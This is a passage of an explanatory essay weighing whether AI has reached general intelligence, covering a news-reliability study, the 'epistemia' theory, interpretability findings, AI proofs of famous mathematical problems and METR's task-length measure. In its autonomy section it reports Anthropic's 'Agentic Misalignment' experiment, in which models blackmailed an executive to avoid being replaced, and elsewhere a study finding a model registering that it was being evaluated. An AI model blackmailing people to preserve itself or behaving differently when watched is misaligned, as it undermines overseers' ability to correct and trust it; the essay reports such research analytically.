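In the first part, Loru and colleagues gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3 and two of Meta's Llama models, 3.1 405B and 4 Maverick. Each had to label the outlet reliable or unreliable, place it on a political scale from left to right, and give keywords explaining the verdict. The models received no definition of reliability and no examples. The researchers compared the verdicts with ratings from NewsGuard, whose experts judge news sites against written criteria,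 and, for 916 outlets, with ratings from a similar service, Media Bias/Fact Check. In the second part, they compared one model with ordinary people.

| What Loru and colleagues compared | Outlets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six models with NewsGuard, on outlets it rates unreliable | 1,098 | 85% to 97% agreement |
| Six models with NewsGuard, on outlets it rates reliable | 1,188 | Less agreement: GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35% |
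| Six models with Media Bias/Fact Check, on outlets of high or low credibility | part of 916 | Often over 90% agreement |
| The same, on outlets of medium credibility | part of 916 | GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%; Gemini was more balanced |
| Gemini with the homepage, then with only the web address | English-language set | F1 score of 0.86, then 0.78 |
| GPT with the homepage, then with only the web address | English-language set | F1 score of 0.79, then 0.77 |
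| Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 members of the public | 27 | Gemini rejected 77% of the outlets that people called reliable |

(An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms against the model.)

The models wrongly rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. Loru and colleagues think this probably reflects training data in which extremist language and misinformation appear together, rather than a partisan preference. The keywords that the models listed as most important on each homepage fit this explanation, since "trump", "biden" and "deep state" kept recurring for the outlets rated unreliable.

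The most suggestive evidence for the reply is that GPT-4o mini did almost as well with only an outlet's web address as it did with the outlet's content. Much of its verdict must therefore have come from what it had learned about the outlet in training. Loru and colleagues take this as a sign of statistical recall rather than evaluation. But informed people do something similar when they judge a newspaper by the reputation they have followed for years, without seeing today's front page. NewsGuard's criteria also include ownership and correction policies, which a homepage may not show.

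For the second part, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian speakers with an average age of 28 and no training in judging sources. Each participant picked five of six criteria and ranked them, then browsed six Italian news sites, where they could read up to two articles per site. They scored every site from 1 to 5 on the chosen criteria and answered yes or no to the question "Is this website reliable?" The session took 15 to 20 minutes.

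Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, divided among a chain of agents. The first ranked the criteria, two more fetched the homepage and the articles, five scored one criterion each, and the last gave the overall verdict. The people had rated 37 sites between them, but some sites blocked automated access, which left 27 for the comparison.

People were about as likely to call a site reliable when NewsGuard rated it unreliable as when NewsGuard rated it reliable. Gemini identified every unreliable site but also rejected many of the reliable ones. Both ranked factual accuracy first among the criteria. Gemini also consistently placed transparency about ownership in its top three, whereas people rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

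That difference in criteria is real, but it is awkward for the reply. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that the emphasis on ownership matches professional fact-checking, and that untrained people often rely on surface cues such as fluency. Anyone shown the two rankings without labels would probably guess that the people had substituted plausibility for verification.

Loru and colleagues nevertheless interpret the shared first choice differently for people and models. In people, they write, it "likely reflects deliberative reasoning", while in models it seems to come from word associations learned in training. But they did not measure deliberation in the people or examine the inside of the models. Their evidence is all outputs, namely verdicts, scores, rankings and keywords. The keywords are especially weak evidence of process, because a model generates its explanation in the same way as any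 other text, and the explanation may not match what led to the verdict. If such evidence does reveal something about how models judge, then behaviour provides some insight into process.

The reply also describes the experiment inaccurately. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that people often withheld firm judgement or lowered their confidence when the evidence was mixed, while models gave confident classifications even when the input flagged uncertainty. The main text of the study reports none of this. Participants had to answer yes or no, and Loru and colleagues describe no measure of confidence and no condition in which the input flagged uncertainty. The reply also says that the models often matched the final verdicts of "human evaluators", which is true only if this means the experts at NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The models' verdicts differed from those of the 50 people in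 the laboratory, the only humans whose choice of criteria the study compared with a model's.

Loru and colleagues say that their small sample limits how far the results generalise. Several of the models were also small and cheap, even for 2025. The study usefully shows that models can agree with experts while ranking reasons differently and having a political skew that an overall accuracy score would hide, but it isn't evidence that models don't evaluate.

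### From an experiment to a theory

Loru and colleagues describe epistemia as an illusion of knowledge that arises when "surface plausibility replaces verification". Two months later, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) built a general theory around the word in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They define it as a structural condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of a claim, so that the user has an answer without having exercised judgement.

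This combines a claim about users with a claim about machines. The first is that users may accept a polished answer without checking it. That risk is real, but it doesn't require the machine to be unintelligent, since a patient may also accept a good doctor's diagnosis without checking it. The second is that no evaluation takes place inside the machine, and only this claim bears on AGI. The news experiment lends some support to the worry about users, because a model can rate an outlet it hasn't looked at, but it hardly tests the claim about machines.

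Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that epistemia persists even when a system's answers are accurate and its stated confidence matches how often it is right. No test score can therefore be evidence against their theory, which has to rest on an argument about how LLMs are built.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues begin by describing text generation as a random walk on a graph. The points of the graph are tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model handles, and the lines between them have probabilities. In symbols, the model draws the next token as $w_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid c_t)$, where $c_t$ is all the text up to step $t$ and $P(\cdot \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of every possible next token. After "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model might give "Austin" a probability of 0.95 and "Houston" 0.02. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. They infer that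 a conclusion is merely where the walk happens to stop.

The probabilities depend on the entire text so far, so the picture fits almost anything that produces text one word at a time, including a person typing. If they depended only on the last word, "is", the picture would describe a very crude machine with no reason to prefer "Austin" to thousands of other words. The picture leaves out how the system arrives at 0.95 for "Austin", which is where any evaluation would have to happen.

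The second part of the argument divides human judgement into seven stages and contrasts each with a step in an LLM. These contrasts explain what Capraro meant by "totally different epistemic pipelines" in the post that *AGI has NOT been achieved* relayed.

| Fault line | People, according to the theory | LLMs, according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
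| Parsing | Make sense of a situation | Cut a string into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on memories, concepts and intuitive physics and psychology | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason with causal models | Rely on surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Monitor uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Must always produce an answer |
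| Value | Stake identity and morals on a judgement | Predict the next token |

Some of these contrasts are clearly right, at least for a bare language model, which has no childhood and nothing to lose. Others are empirical claims, and there is already evidence against the one about metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. In the medical study that the reply itself cites, GPT-4o usually declined to answer questions after Gu and colleagues removed the images. A model has to produce some output, but that output can be a refusal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that an expression of doubt is just more text, with no internal signal of confidence behind it. Only examining the model's internal workings can settle whether such a signal exists.

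Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about users but think the seven-stage comparison is unfair. It compares a person who has a body, colleagues, instruments and institutions that catch mistakes with a model that lacks its tools, its users and the organisations that check its output. They argue that much of the gap comes from this setup. People often mistake correlation for cause, are overconfident and fail to suspend judgement, and practices such as replication and adversarial review exist to make up for this. In the Rome experiment, for example, the 50 participants were left alone with a website for a few minutes and did no better than chance.

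Cabitza and Colombo don't support the essay's position. They deny that an LLM understands anything, and compare it to a telescope, which doesn't perceive but is indispensable to astronomers. They object, however, that describing the machine's inner workings can't settle the standing of the text it produces, any more than describing a pen's movements can show whether a legal argument written with it is sound.

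### Is prediction a sufficient explanation?

Alfredo Vannacci argues in a letter to *Nature* that statistical prediction is enough to explain what LLMs do, so his argument doesn't depend on the seven stages. Chen and colleagues treat both minds and models as black boxes and judge them by their outputs, but Vannacci says that only the mind is a black box. He writes that establishing AGI would require showing that the mechanism alone cannot fully account for a system's behaviour.

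The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system, and Keller and Eisenmann use them to show what is missing from our understanding of LLMs. The top level is the problem the system solves, the middle level is the procedure it uses, and the bottom level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers know an LLM's physical parts very well. They also know its training objective, which looks like the top level. But they mostly don't know the procedures in between, because the billions of numbers that make them up were set by training, not by a programmer.

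"It predicts the next token" describes the model's task. That description fits "Austin" and "Houston" equally well as answers to the question about Dallas, so it can't fully explain why the model gives the right one. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, which has led animals to defend territories and form social bonds, although its objectives amount to little more than survival and reproduction. A simple objective can produce complicated mechanisms if they help to meet it. Prediction is also no longer the only objective, since developers then train models on human preferences and on solving problems.

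Vannacci's test for AGI also seems impossible to pass. It requires a machine to do more than its mechanism can account for, but everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. If brains are physical, the same is true of them. Yet if neuroscientists traced, cell by cell, how a mathematician produced a proof, nobody would conclude that she wasn't intelligent. Vannacci could reply that people count as intelligent whatever neuroscience finds, because the concept of intelligence was modelled on them. But then the difference between people and machines lies in where the concept came from, and it no longer matters whose workings we can explain.

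### What researchers have found inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out the missing middle level by tracing what happens in a model as it answers. The most detailed public example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024.

Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network that is easier to interpret, with 30 million "features" that often correspond to one recognisable concept each, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they diagrammed which features influenced which others. The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by suppressing or activating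 features in the original and observing what changed.

One of their prompts was the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a chain in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the chain. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step helps produce the answer, because a model completing the prompt from a memorised sentence about Dallas would not switch to the capital of California.

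More surprisingly for a next-word predictor, the model picked out possible rhymes before starting the line that would end in one. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model finished the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. Changing those features at the line break, and only there, changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words of this sort in about half of the poems they examined.

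They also report signs of simple circuits that track how far the model's knowledge extends. They call these circuits primitive, but *Fault Lines* says that LLMs lack metacognition "entirely" and have no internal monitors of uncertainty.

Other work challenges the statement by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that there is "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". Keller and Eisenmann review a 2024 experiment in which Bürger and colleagues fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and recorded the activity in its middle layers. A simple classifier used this activity to sort new statements into true and false with 94% accuracy. The statements were unambiguous, and the result shows only that the model contains this information, not that it uses it when it answers. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the later layers can lose the information, so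 a model may produce a falsehood even though its earlier layers separated true from false. This defect is different from having no internal trace of the distinction.

Research went further in the same direction in July 2026. According to the summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude maintains a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. They call this set a "global workspace", psychologists' term for the part of the mind that makes information widely available to the rest. The name suggests a close likeness to human thought, but a finding about how information flows in a network doesn't by itself justify that suggestion.

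This evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the examples they present are the successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. They studied one model, which their employer sells. Keller and Eisenmann also describe an earlier attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2, which worked well for more than 1,000 of them but failed for the vast majority. One commenter at Leiter Reports thought the essay too optimistic but still judged that findings about circuits make it very strained to say that LLMs only interpolate.

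The findings refute the claim that models contain only associations between words, but they don't establish general intelligence, because a chess program also plans ahead and a pocket calculator also takes intermediate steps.

### Can computation only imitate thought?

Discoveries of this kind would not persuade Edward Feser, who argues that a computer responds only to the physical properties of symbols, which philosophers call syntax, and never to their meaning, or semantics. The letters l-o-v-e usually express the concept of love, so a program that handles the letters skilfully can produce the sort of thing a person would write. In his view, more data or a better algorithm makes the imitation more convincing but adds no grasp of meaning, just as better equipment doesn't bring a stage magician any closer to real magic. To him, a "Texas" feature would be a pattern of numbers that means Texas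 only to the researchers who labelled it.

He does have a point about the labels. Swapping Texas for California shows that the feature plays part of the role that a thought of Texas would play in a person. Whether playing that role is enough for meaning is an old philosophical question that no experiment on Claude can answer.

But the argument needs a further premise. A neuron doesn't respond to meanings either. It responds to chemical and electrical signals, and a child learns the word "love" from sounds, faces and hugs, which are all physical. One of Feser's readers asked how people could understand meaning through such interactions if meaning isn't reducible to the physical. Anyone who thinks the brain's organisation makes understanding possible has to explain why no other organised system could understand. Feser refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for the full argument, and several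 of his supporters in the comments hold that human beings have a rational nature that no artefact could acquire. Someone who doesn't share that view has little reason to accept that computation can only imitate.

Feser also treats evidence inconsistently. When a program mishandles an unusual use of a word, he takes this to show that it doesn't understand. When developers fix the problem, he says they have only improved the simulation. If failures count as evidence against understanding, successes should count as at least some evidence for it. If neither counts, his case rests entirely on the argument about syntax.

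### How different is too different?

Maudlin's version is more moderate. He thinks we rightly call others intelligent when we have reason to believe they do something "appropriately similar" to what we do, and he would extend this to a silicon-based alien. So the process needn't be human, but he doesn't say how similar to ours it must be.

Keller and Eisenmann criticise treating thought as something a system either has at a human level or lacks completely. That view takes one clear difference between people and models on a cognitive task as proof that the model lacks the ability, even though such abilities vary in degree among people too. Keller and Eisenmann cite a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues (2026), in which a machine may count as understanding something when judged by what it can do, but not when judged by whether it has satisfactory internal models. Both sides of the *Nature*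 exchange could accept that the answer depends on the test and still disagree about which test matters for AGI.

Producing answers differently from people does not in itself disqualify a system from being generally intelligent. Professional fact-checkers and the public also judge websites by different criteria, but nobody concludes that either group lacks judgement. Defenders of the essay should worry about a process that gives the right answers in some cases for reasons that don't apply in others, as GPT-3.5 showed by failing when the bag became transparent. Wider tests can often reveal such a process, but they can only cover cases that somebody has thought of.

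Tests also have a weakness in that a model may pick up signs that it is being tested, and looking inside the model can help detect this. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a method that Anthropic published in May 2026 for translating a model's internal activity into readable English. On a benchmark of programming problems, the translations showed the model registering that it was in an evaluation on 26% of the problems, far more often than its visible answers suggested. In real conversations with users, the figure was below 1%. Anthropic's paper acknowledges that the method has structural problems, and the percentages don't show that the model behaved any differently as a result. Chen and colleagues are right that we don't look inside people's heads before we call them intelligent, but we mostly can't, and we know that people also behave differently when they think they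 are being assessed.

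## Do AI proofs of open mathematical problems count as general intelligence?

An AI proof of an open problem is harder to explain away than a high exam score, because there is no answer key to leak. Quattrociocchi and colleagues address such proofs in three sentences near the end of their Substack text, writing that correct AI proofs of "specific Erdős problems" don't alter their verdict. They share a view they attribute to "mathematicians such as Terence Tao", that the proofs mainly reflect fast searching and recombining of existing techniques. They add that some Erdős problems have stayed open because they are obscure rather than deep.

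In February 2026 this was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Much stronger evidence has arrived since then.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed many problems, some of which became central questions in mathematics. The problems are scattered across so many sources that people have wasted effort on ones that others had already solved, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Thomas Bloom now keeps an online index of them, which at the end of October 2025 listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

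A problem can be listed as "open" in the index because nobody has noticed that it was solved. Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten such problems. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since that October, mostly through similar literature searches. In at least two cases, though, a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

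Problem #728 is the best-known early example of an original proof. The task is to find infinitely many whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $n!$ means 1 × 2 × … × $n$, and $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by more than a fixed multiple of $\log n$. With $a=5$, $b=7$ and $n=10$, the first product is 604,800 and the second is 7,257,600, which is 12 times the first. With $a=4$, $b=6$ and $n=8$, the division leaves a remainder. A sensible version of the problem has to exclude trivial answers, such as those where $a$, $b$ and $n$ are all equal.

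The solution begins by setting $n=2m$, $a=m$ and $b=m+k$, so that $k$ is the excess. The condition then becomes

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \;\text{ divides }\; \binom{2m}{m}$$

where $\binom{x}{y}$ is the number of ways to choose $y$ things from $x$. A 19th-century theorem by Ernst Kummer says how often a prime $p$ divides the number on the right: once for every carry when you add $m$ to itself in base $p$. For $m=5$, the binary sum 101 + 101 has two carries, so $\binom{10}{5}=252$ is divisible by 4 but not by 8. Most large values of $m$ produce plenty of carries in every small base, whereas the number on the left usually contains only a few factors of each small prime. A counting argument then shows that suitable values of $m$ never run out.

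GPT-5.2 Pro produced its proof of Erdős problem #728 on 4 January 2026, and Harmonic's Aristotle system translated it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People had chosen the problem, repaired Erdős's faulty wording and given the model some early feedback. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes #728 as open but minor, and says it was solved with known methods. Problem #397, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved that month, turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

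The same thing happened on a larger scale when a team ran an AI system on 700 conjectures that Bloom's index listed as open and had human experts evaluate the promising results. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the team counted 13 problems as addressed. The AI found seemingly new solutions to five by itself, less than 1% of the 700. The other eight already had solutions in the literature, so the reply's remark about obscurity was fair for most of the 13.

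### Did the reply represent Tao fairly?

Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is probably the best-known living mathematician, and he started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The reply relies on a remark by Tao, but its reference list contains nothing by him, so readers can't look the remark up.

His published comments are mostly consistent with this. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted him as saying current models were "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", work he called tedious and thankless. He also warned that their "scattered successes" came amid a great many unreported failures. The Decoder reported his view that the result on #728 showed more about speed than about difficulty.

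But Tao also regarded #728 as a milestone, because the model had solved it "more or less autonomously" without copying a solution from the literature. According to *AI Solves Erdős Problem #728* (2026), he was most interested in how quickly AI could now write and rewrite explanations of a proof. The reply invokes Tao in the same sentence that denies models have "domain-general problem-solving strategies", but none of these comments addresses whether they do. The reply represents his views on the mathematics fairly, but its conclusion about general ability does not seem to come from him.

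A later Erdős result fits the reply's description less well. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of problem #1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years without success, according to Physics World. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that everyone who tried it had started with the same standard sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who sometimes worked with Price, recognised that the answer was special and alerted experts.

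### From low-hanging fruit to the Riemann hypothesis

Physics World also reported that OpenAI had used AI to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This is one of Erdős's most famous problems, so his list of problems no longer supports the argument that AI has solved only obscure ones.

Bigger results followed. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof. In September, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Scientific American reported that the model used an approach Diego Córdoba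 and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The approach adds an outside force to the fluid. By 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had used AI to obtain a stronger result without such a force.

**Yang–Mills theory.** On 26 October, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*), and physicists now use it to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof is the first to show that the quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

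OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who held it back from publication while they checked it. A computer can check that a formal proof is valid, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that people still have to check whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The model finished a proof that no one else had been able to complete, but its construction relied on a good deal of earlier human work, which the committee found the submission didn't properly credit.

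In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new partial result while trying. Mathematicians have a smooth formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never gets much larger than the square root of that number. For a million, the square root is 1,000, and the formula misses the true count of 78,498 primes by about 130.

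On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Williams thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Rubinstein checked all 175,187 files himself and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis is proved, and so is a generalised version that covers a family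 of related functions.

Alpöge chose the approach. He says he wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. There, Claude suggested a crucial step that he thinks will astonish other mathematicians, and it handled techniques that he says he has little mastery of. The work took months of expert guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Quanta's contrast between it and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

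### Is it still only recombination?

The claim that AI solves only obscure or easy problems is now false, though it was defensible in February. Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The claim that AI recombines existing techniques is harder to test, because it may well be true of the new proofs too. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof appears, on very early analysis, to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited by Torres, thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The new Navier–Stokes proof also follows a route that experts thought might work. It builds an approximate solution numerically,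 then uses rigorous methods to turn it into an exact one.

Human mathematicians work this way too. They take tools from one area into another, and the hard part is usually finding which tools fit and making them work together. If "recombination" covers both #728 and the Riemann hypothesis, the word no longer indicates how difficult a problem was or how much ability the solution required. The reply could mean, more strictly, that models never introduce a new idea, but then it would need a definition of "new". Alpöge describes some of the ideas in his proof as new. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the older dismissal in the title of his post that day, "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", which Torres lists among the first reactions.

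### Proof and understanding

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

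A week later, Sanderson (2026) explained the reasoning in *If math is more than proof*, published on Tao's blog. A proof used to show that somebody understood something, but it loses that value if a machine can generate it without anyone understanding it. Sanderson wants universities to credit good explanations as they have credited new proofs. Tao (2026) had already used Navier–Stokes as an example in a post on 3 September. He argued that a solution would hardly change weather forecasting, and that one produced mainly by AI might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

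The medallists were worried about what *people* understand, so their declaration doesn't support the reply, though it shares the reply's view that a correct result isn't everything. They would have the same complaint about a human genius whose proofs nobody could follow, and nobody would doubt that person's intelligence.

The November results show how far explanation can lag behind proof. Tao ranked three of them by how "digested" they were. A result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came with a readable proof, the Navier–Stokes paper still needed to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean. Within two days of the Riemann proof's release, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean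 code for the main argument. In January, Tao had been most impressed by how quickly AI could rewrite explanations, but that ability wasn't yet enough for a proof of this size. Explaining one's work is surely among the cognitive tasks that people can do, so this shortfall is a gap by Chen and colleagues' standard too, although it may not last.

### What a proof says about other abilities

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison also supports the reply, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

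Mathematics is much broader than chess. The results of 2026 concern prime numbers, fluids and quantum fields, and even earlier systems could work in several areas. In a November 2025 study described by Quanta Magazine, a system called AlphaEvolve tackled 67 problems, slightly improving on the best known solution to 23 of them and matching it on 36. Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team got comparable results in a day or two, in fields where many of them weren't experts. This is evidence of transfer, but only within mathematics.

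Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check an answer. A model can make thousands of bad attempts at a proof without harming anyone, as long as Lean rejects them. Doctors and judges have no such checker. Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a formal proof matches the written mathematics, and problems have tended to arise there. The Yang–Mills submission fell short at first because its formal theorem didn't fully capture the claim. Torres also cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement didn't correspond to the written one.

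Models can do some of this less formal work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

None of this shows that the same models are reliable outside mathematics. A model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis might still invent a description of an X-ray it was never shown. According to Tao, Alpöge used an internal model, so outsiders can't test it on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues never relied on mathematics alone, and the new proofs greatly strengthen their case for depth in one of the domains they list. But Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus are still right that success in mathematics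 doesn't establish ability across domains.

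## Does general intelligence require long-term goals and independence from human help?

Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and guided Claude for months before they had a proof. In February, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had given this kind of dependence as one reason to deny that AGI has arrived. They write that language models "lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning", and rely heavily on people to formulate their tasks, evaluate the results and correct the mistakes. They call these limitations central but list them in one sentence and cite no evidence for any of them.

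A system can have one of these limitations without the others. A builder renovating someone else's kitchen works for weeks towards a goal he didn't choose, and he may need little correction. A four-year-old has plenty of her own goals, but she can't work on anything for weeks and needs an adult's help. So finishing a long task doesn't show that a model has goals of its own, nor does working under supervision show that it would fail alone.

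### Goals of one's own

Chen and colleagues concede this point but write that "intelligence does not require autonomy", in the passage that Will Conner quoted at Daily Nous. They add that even coding agents, which can draft features and fix bugs automatically, typically start only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, as a system that gives accurate answers but only when somebody asks. In Conner's summary, they also argue that intelligence and autonomy are easy to confuse because people happen to have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence.

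The oracle is a good answer to anyone who thinks an intelligent machine must act without being asked. A programmer could write a few lines of code that run a model every morning and tell it to find something useful to do, and nobody would think that this code had made the model intelligent. People also vary a great deal in initiative, and an accountant who does nothing until a client calls can still be brilliant.

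Conner's objection is harder to dismiss. He finds it plausible that a system isn't generally intelligent unless it can apply what it knows in one field to another, set itself new goals when it meets something unfamiliar, and change course as it works towards them. Chen and colleagues deny that autonomy is *constitutive* of intelligence, but Conner worries that it may be a *necessary condition*. Their denial doesn't rule this out, because something can be necessary for thinking without being part of what thinking is, as oxygen is for people.

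He presents the condition as a reasonable position that some experts have defended, without arguing for it himself, and says that Chen and colleagues should have given it more than a paragraph. Whether models meet it depends on what counts as a new goal. An agent that is fixing a bug may find that the real fault is in another file and decide to repair that first, which is a new goal in a modest sense. If the goal has to be ultimate, something the system pursues for its own sake and didn't get from anyone else, LLMs probably don't meet the condition. But it isn't clear why general intelligence would require that. People get hunger from biology and much of their ambition from their parents, and this doesn't make them worse at solving problems.

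Noticing what is worth doing is a more important ability that lies between these two. A good nurse sees that a patient who hasn't complained is getting worse, and a good scientist picks a fruitful question. These are cognitive tasks by any ordinary standard, and Chen and colleagues start from a definition that covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. An oracle never has to notice what is worth doing, because its visitors bring the questions. It is also assumed to be accurate, so nobody needs to check its answers, and comparing models to it doesn't answer the complaint that they depend on people for evaluation and correction.

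Conner also says that, if the condition is right, LLMs are incapable of general intelligence even in principle. That seems too strong. Software around a model can store a goal, repeat it in the model's prompts and feed back the results of the model's actions, so his condition could rule out at most a language model without such software.

Another commenter at Daily Nous, Andrew, asked about studies in which models had apparently pursued their own goals against instructions, for instance by blackmailing their users. A commenter called "Not so fast" replied that they knew of credulous journalism but no experiments, and that a chatbot that begs for freedom is only producing text like the text it learned from. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) does report such an experiment. Anthropic gave models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company, and some of them blackmailed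 an executive to avoid being replaced. This is harder to dismiss as imitation, because the models acted instead of just chatting. But the researchers wrote the scenario and gave the models their job. The experiment shows that a model can work against people's wishes within a task, but not that it has lasting goals.

The main measurements of 2026 all concern work that people assigned, so they give no reason to withdraw the statement that models lack persistent goals. Models do assigned work partly because developers want them to. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, reported in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also said that any further automation must depend on the company's ability to preserve human control. These restrictions leave open whether a model could set a research agenda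 if it were allowed to.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Stamina is easier to measure than goals. The best-known figures come from METR, which introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use experts' estimates instead.
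2. An agent, which is a model plus software that lets it use tools, attempts each task in six independent runs.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time that people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes. It can be written as

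$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

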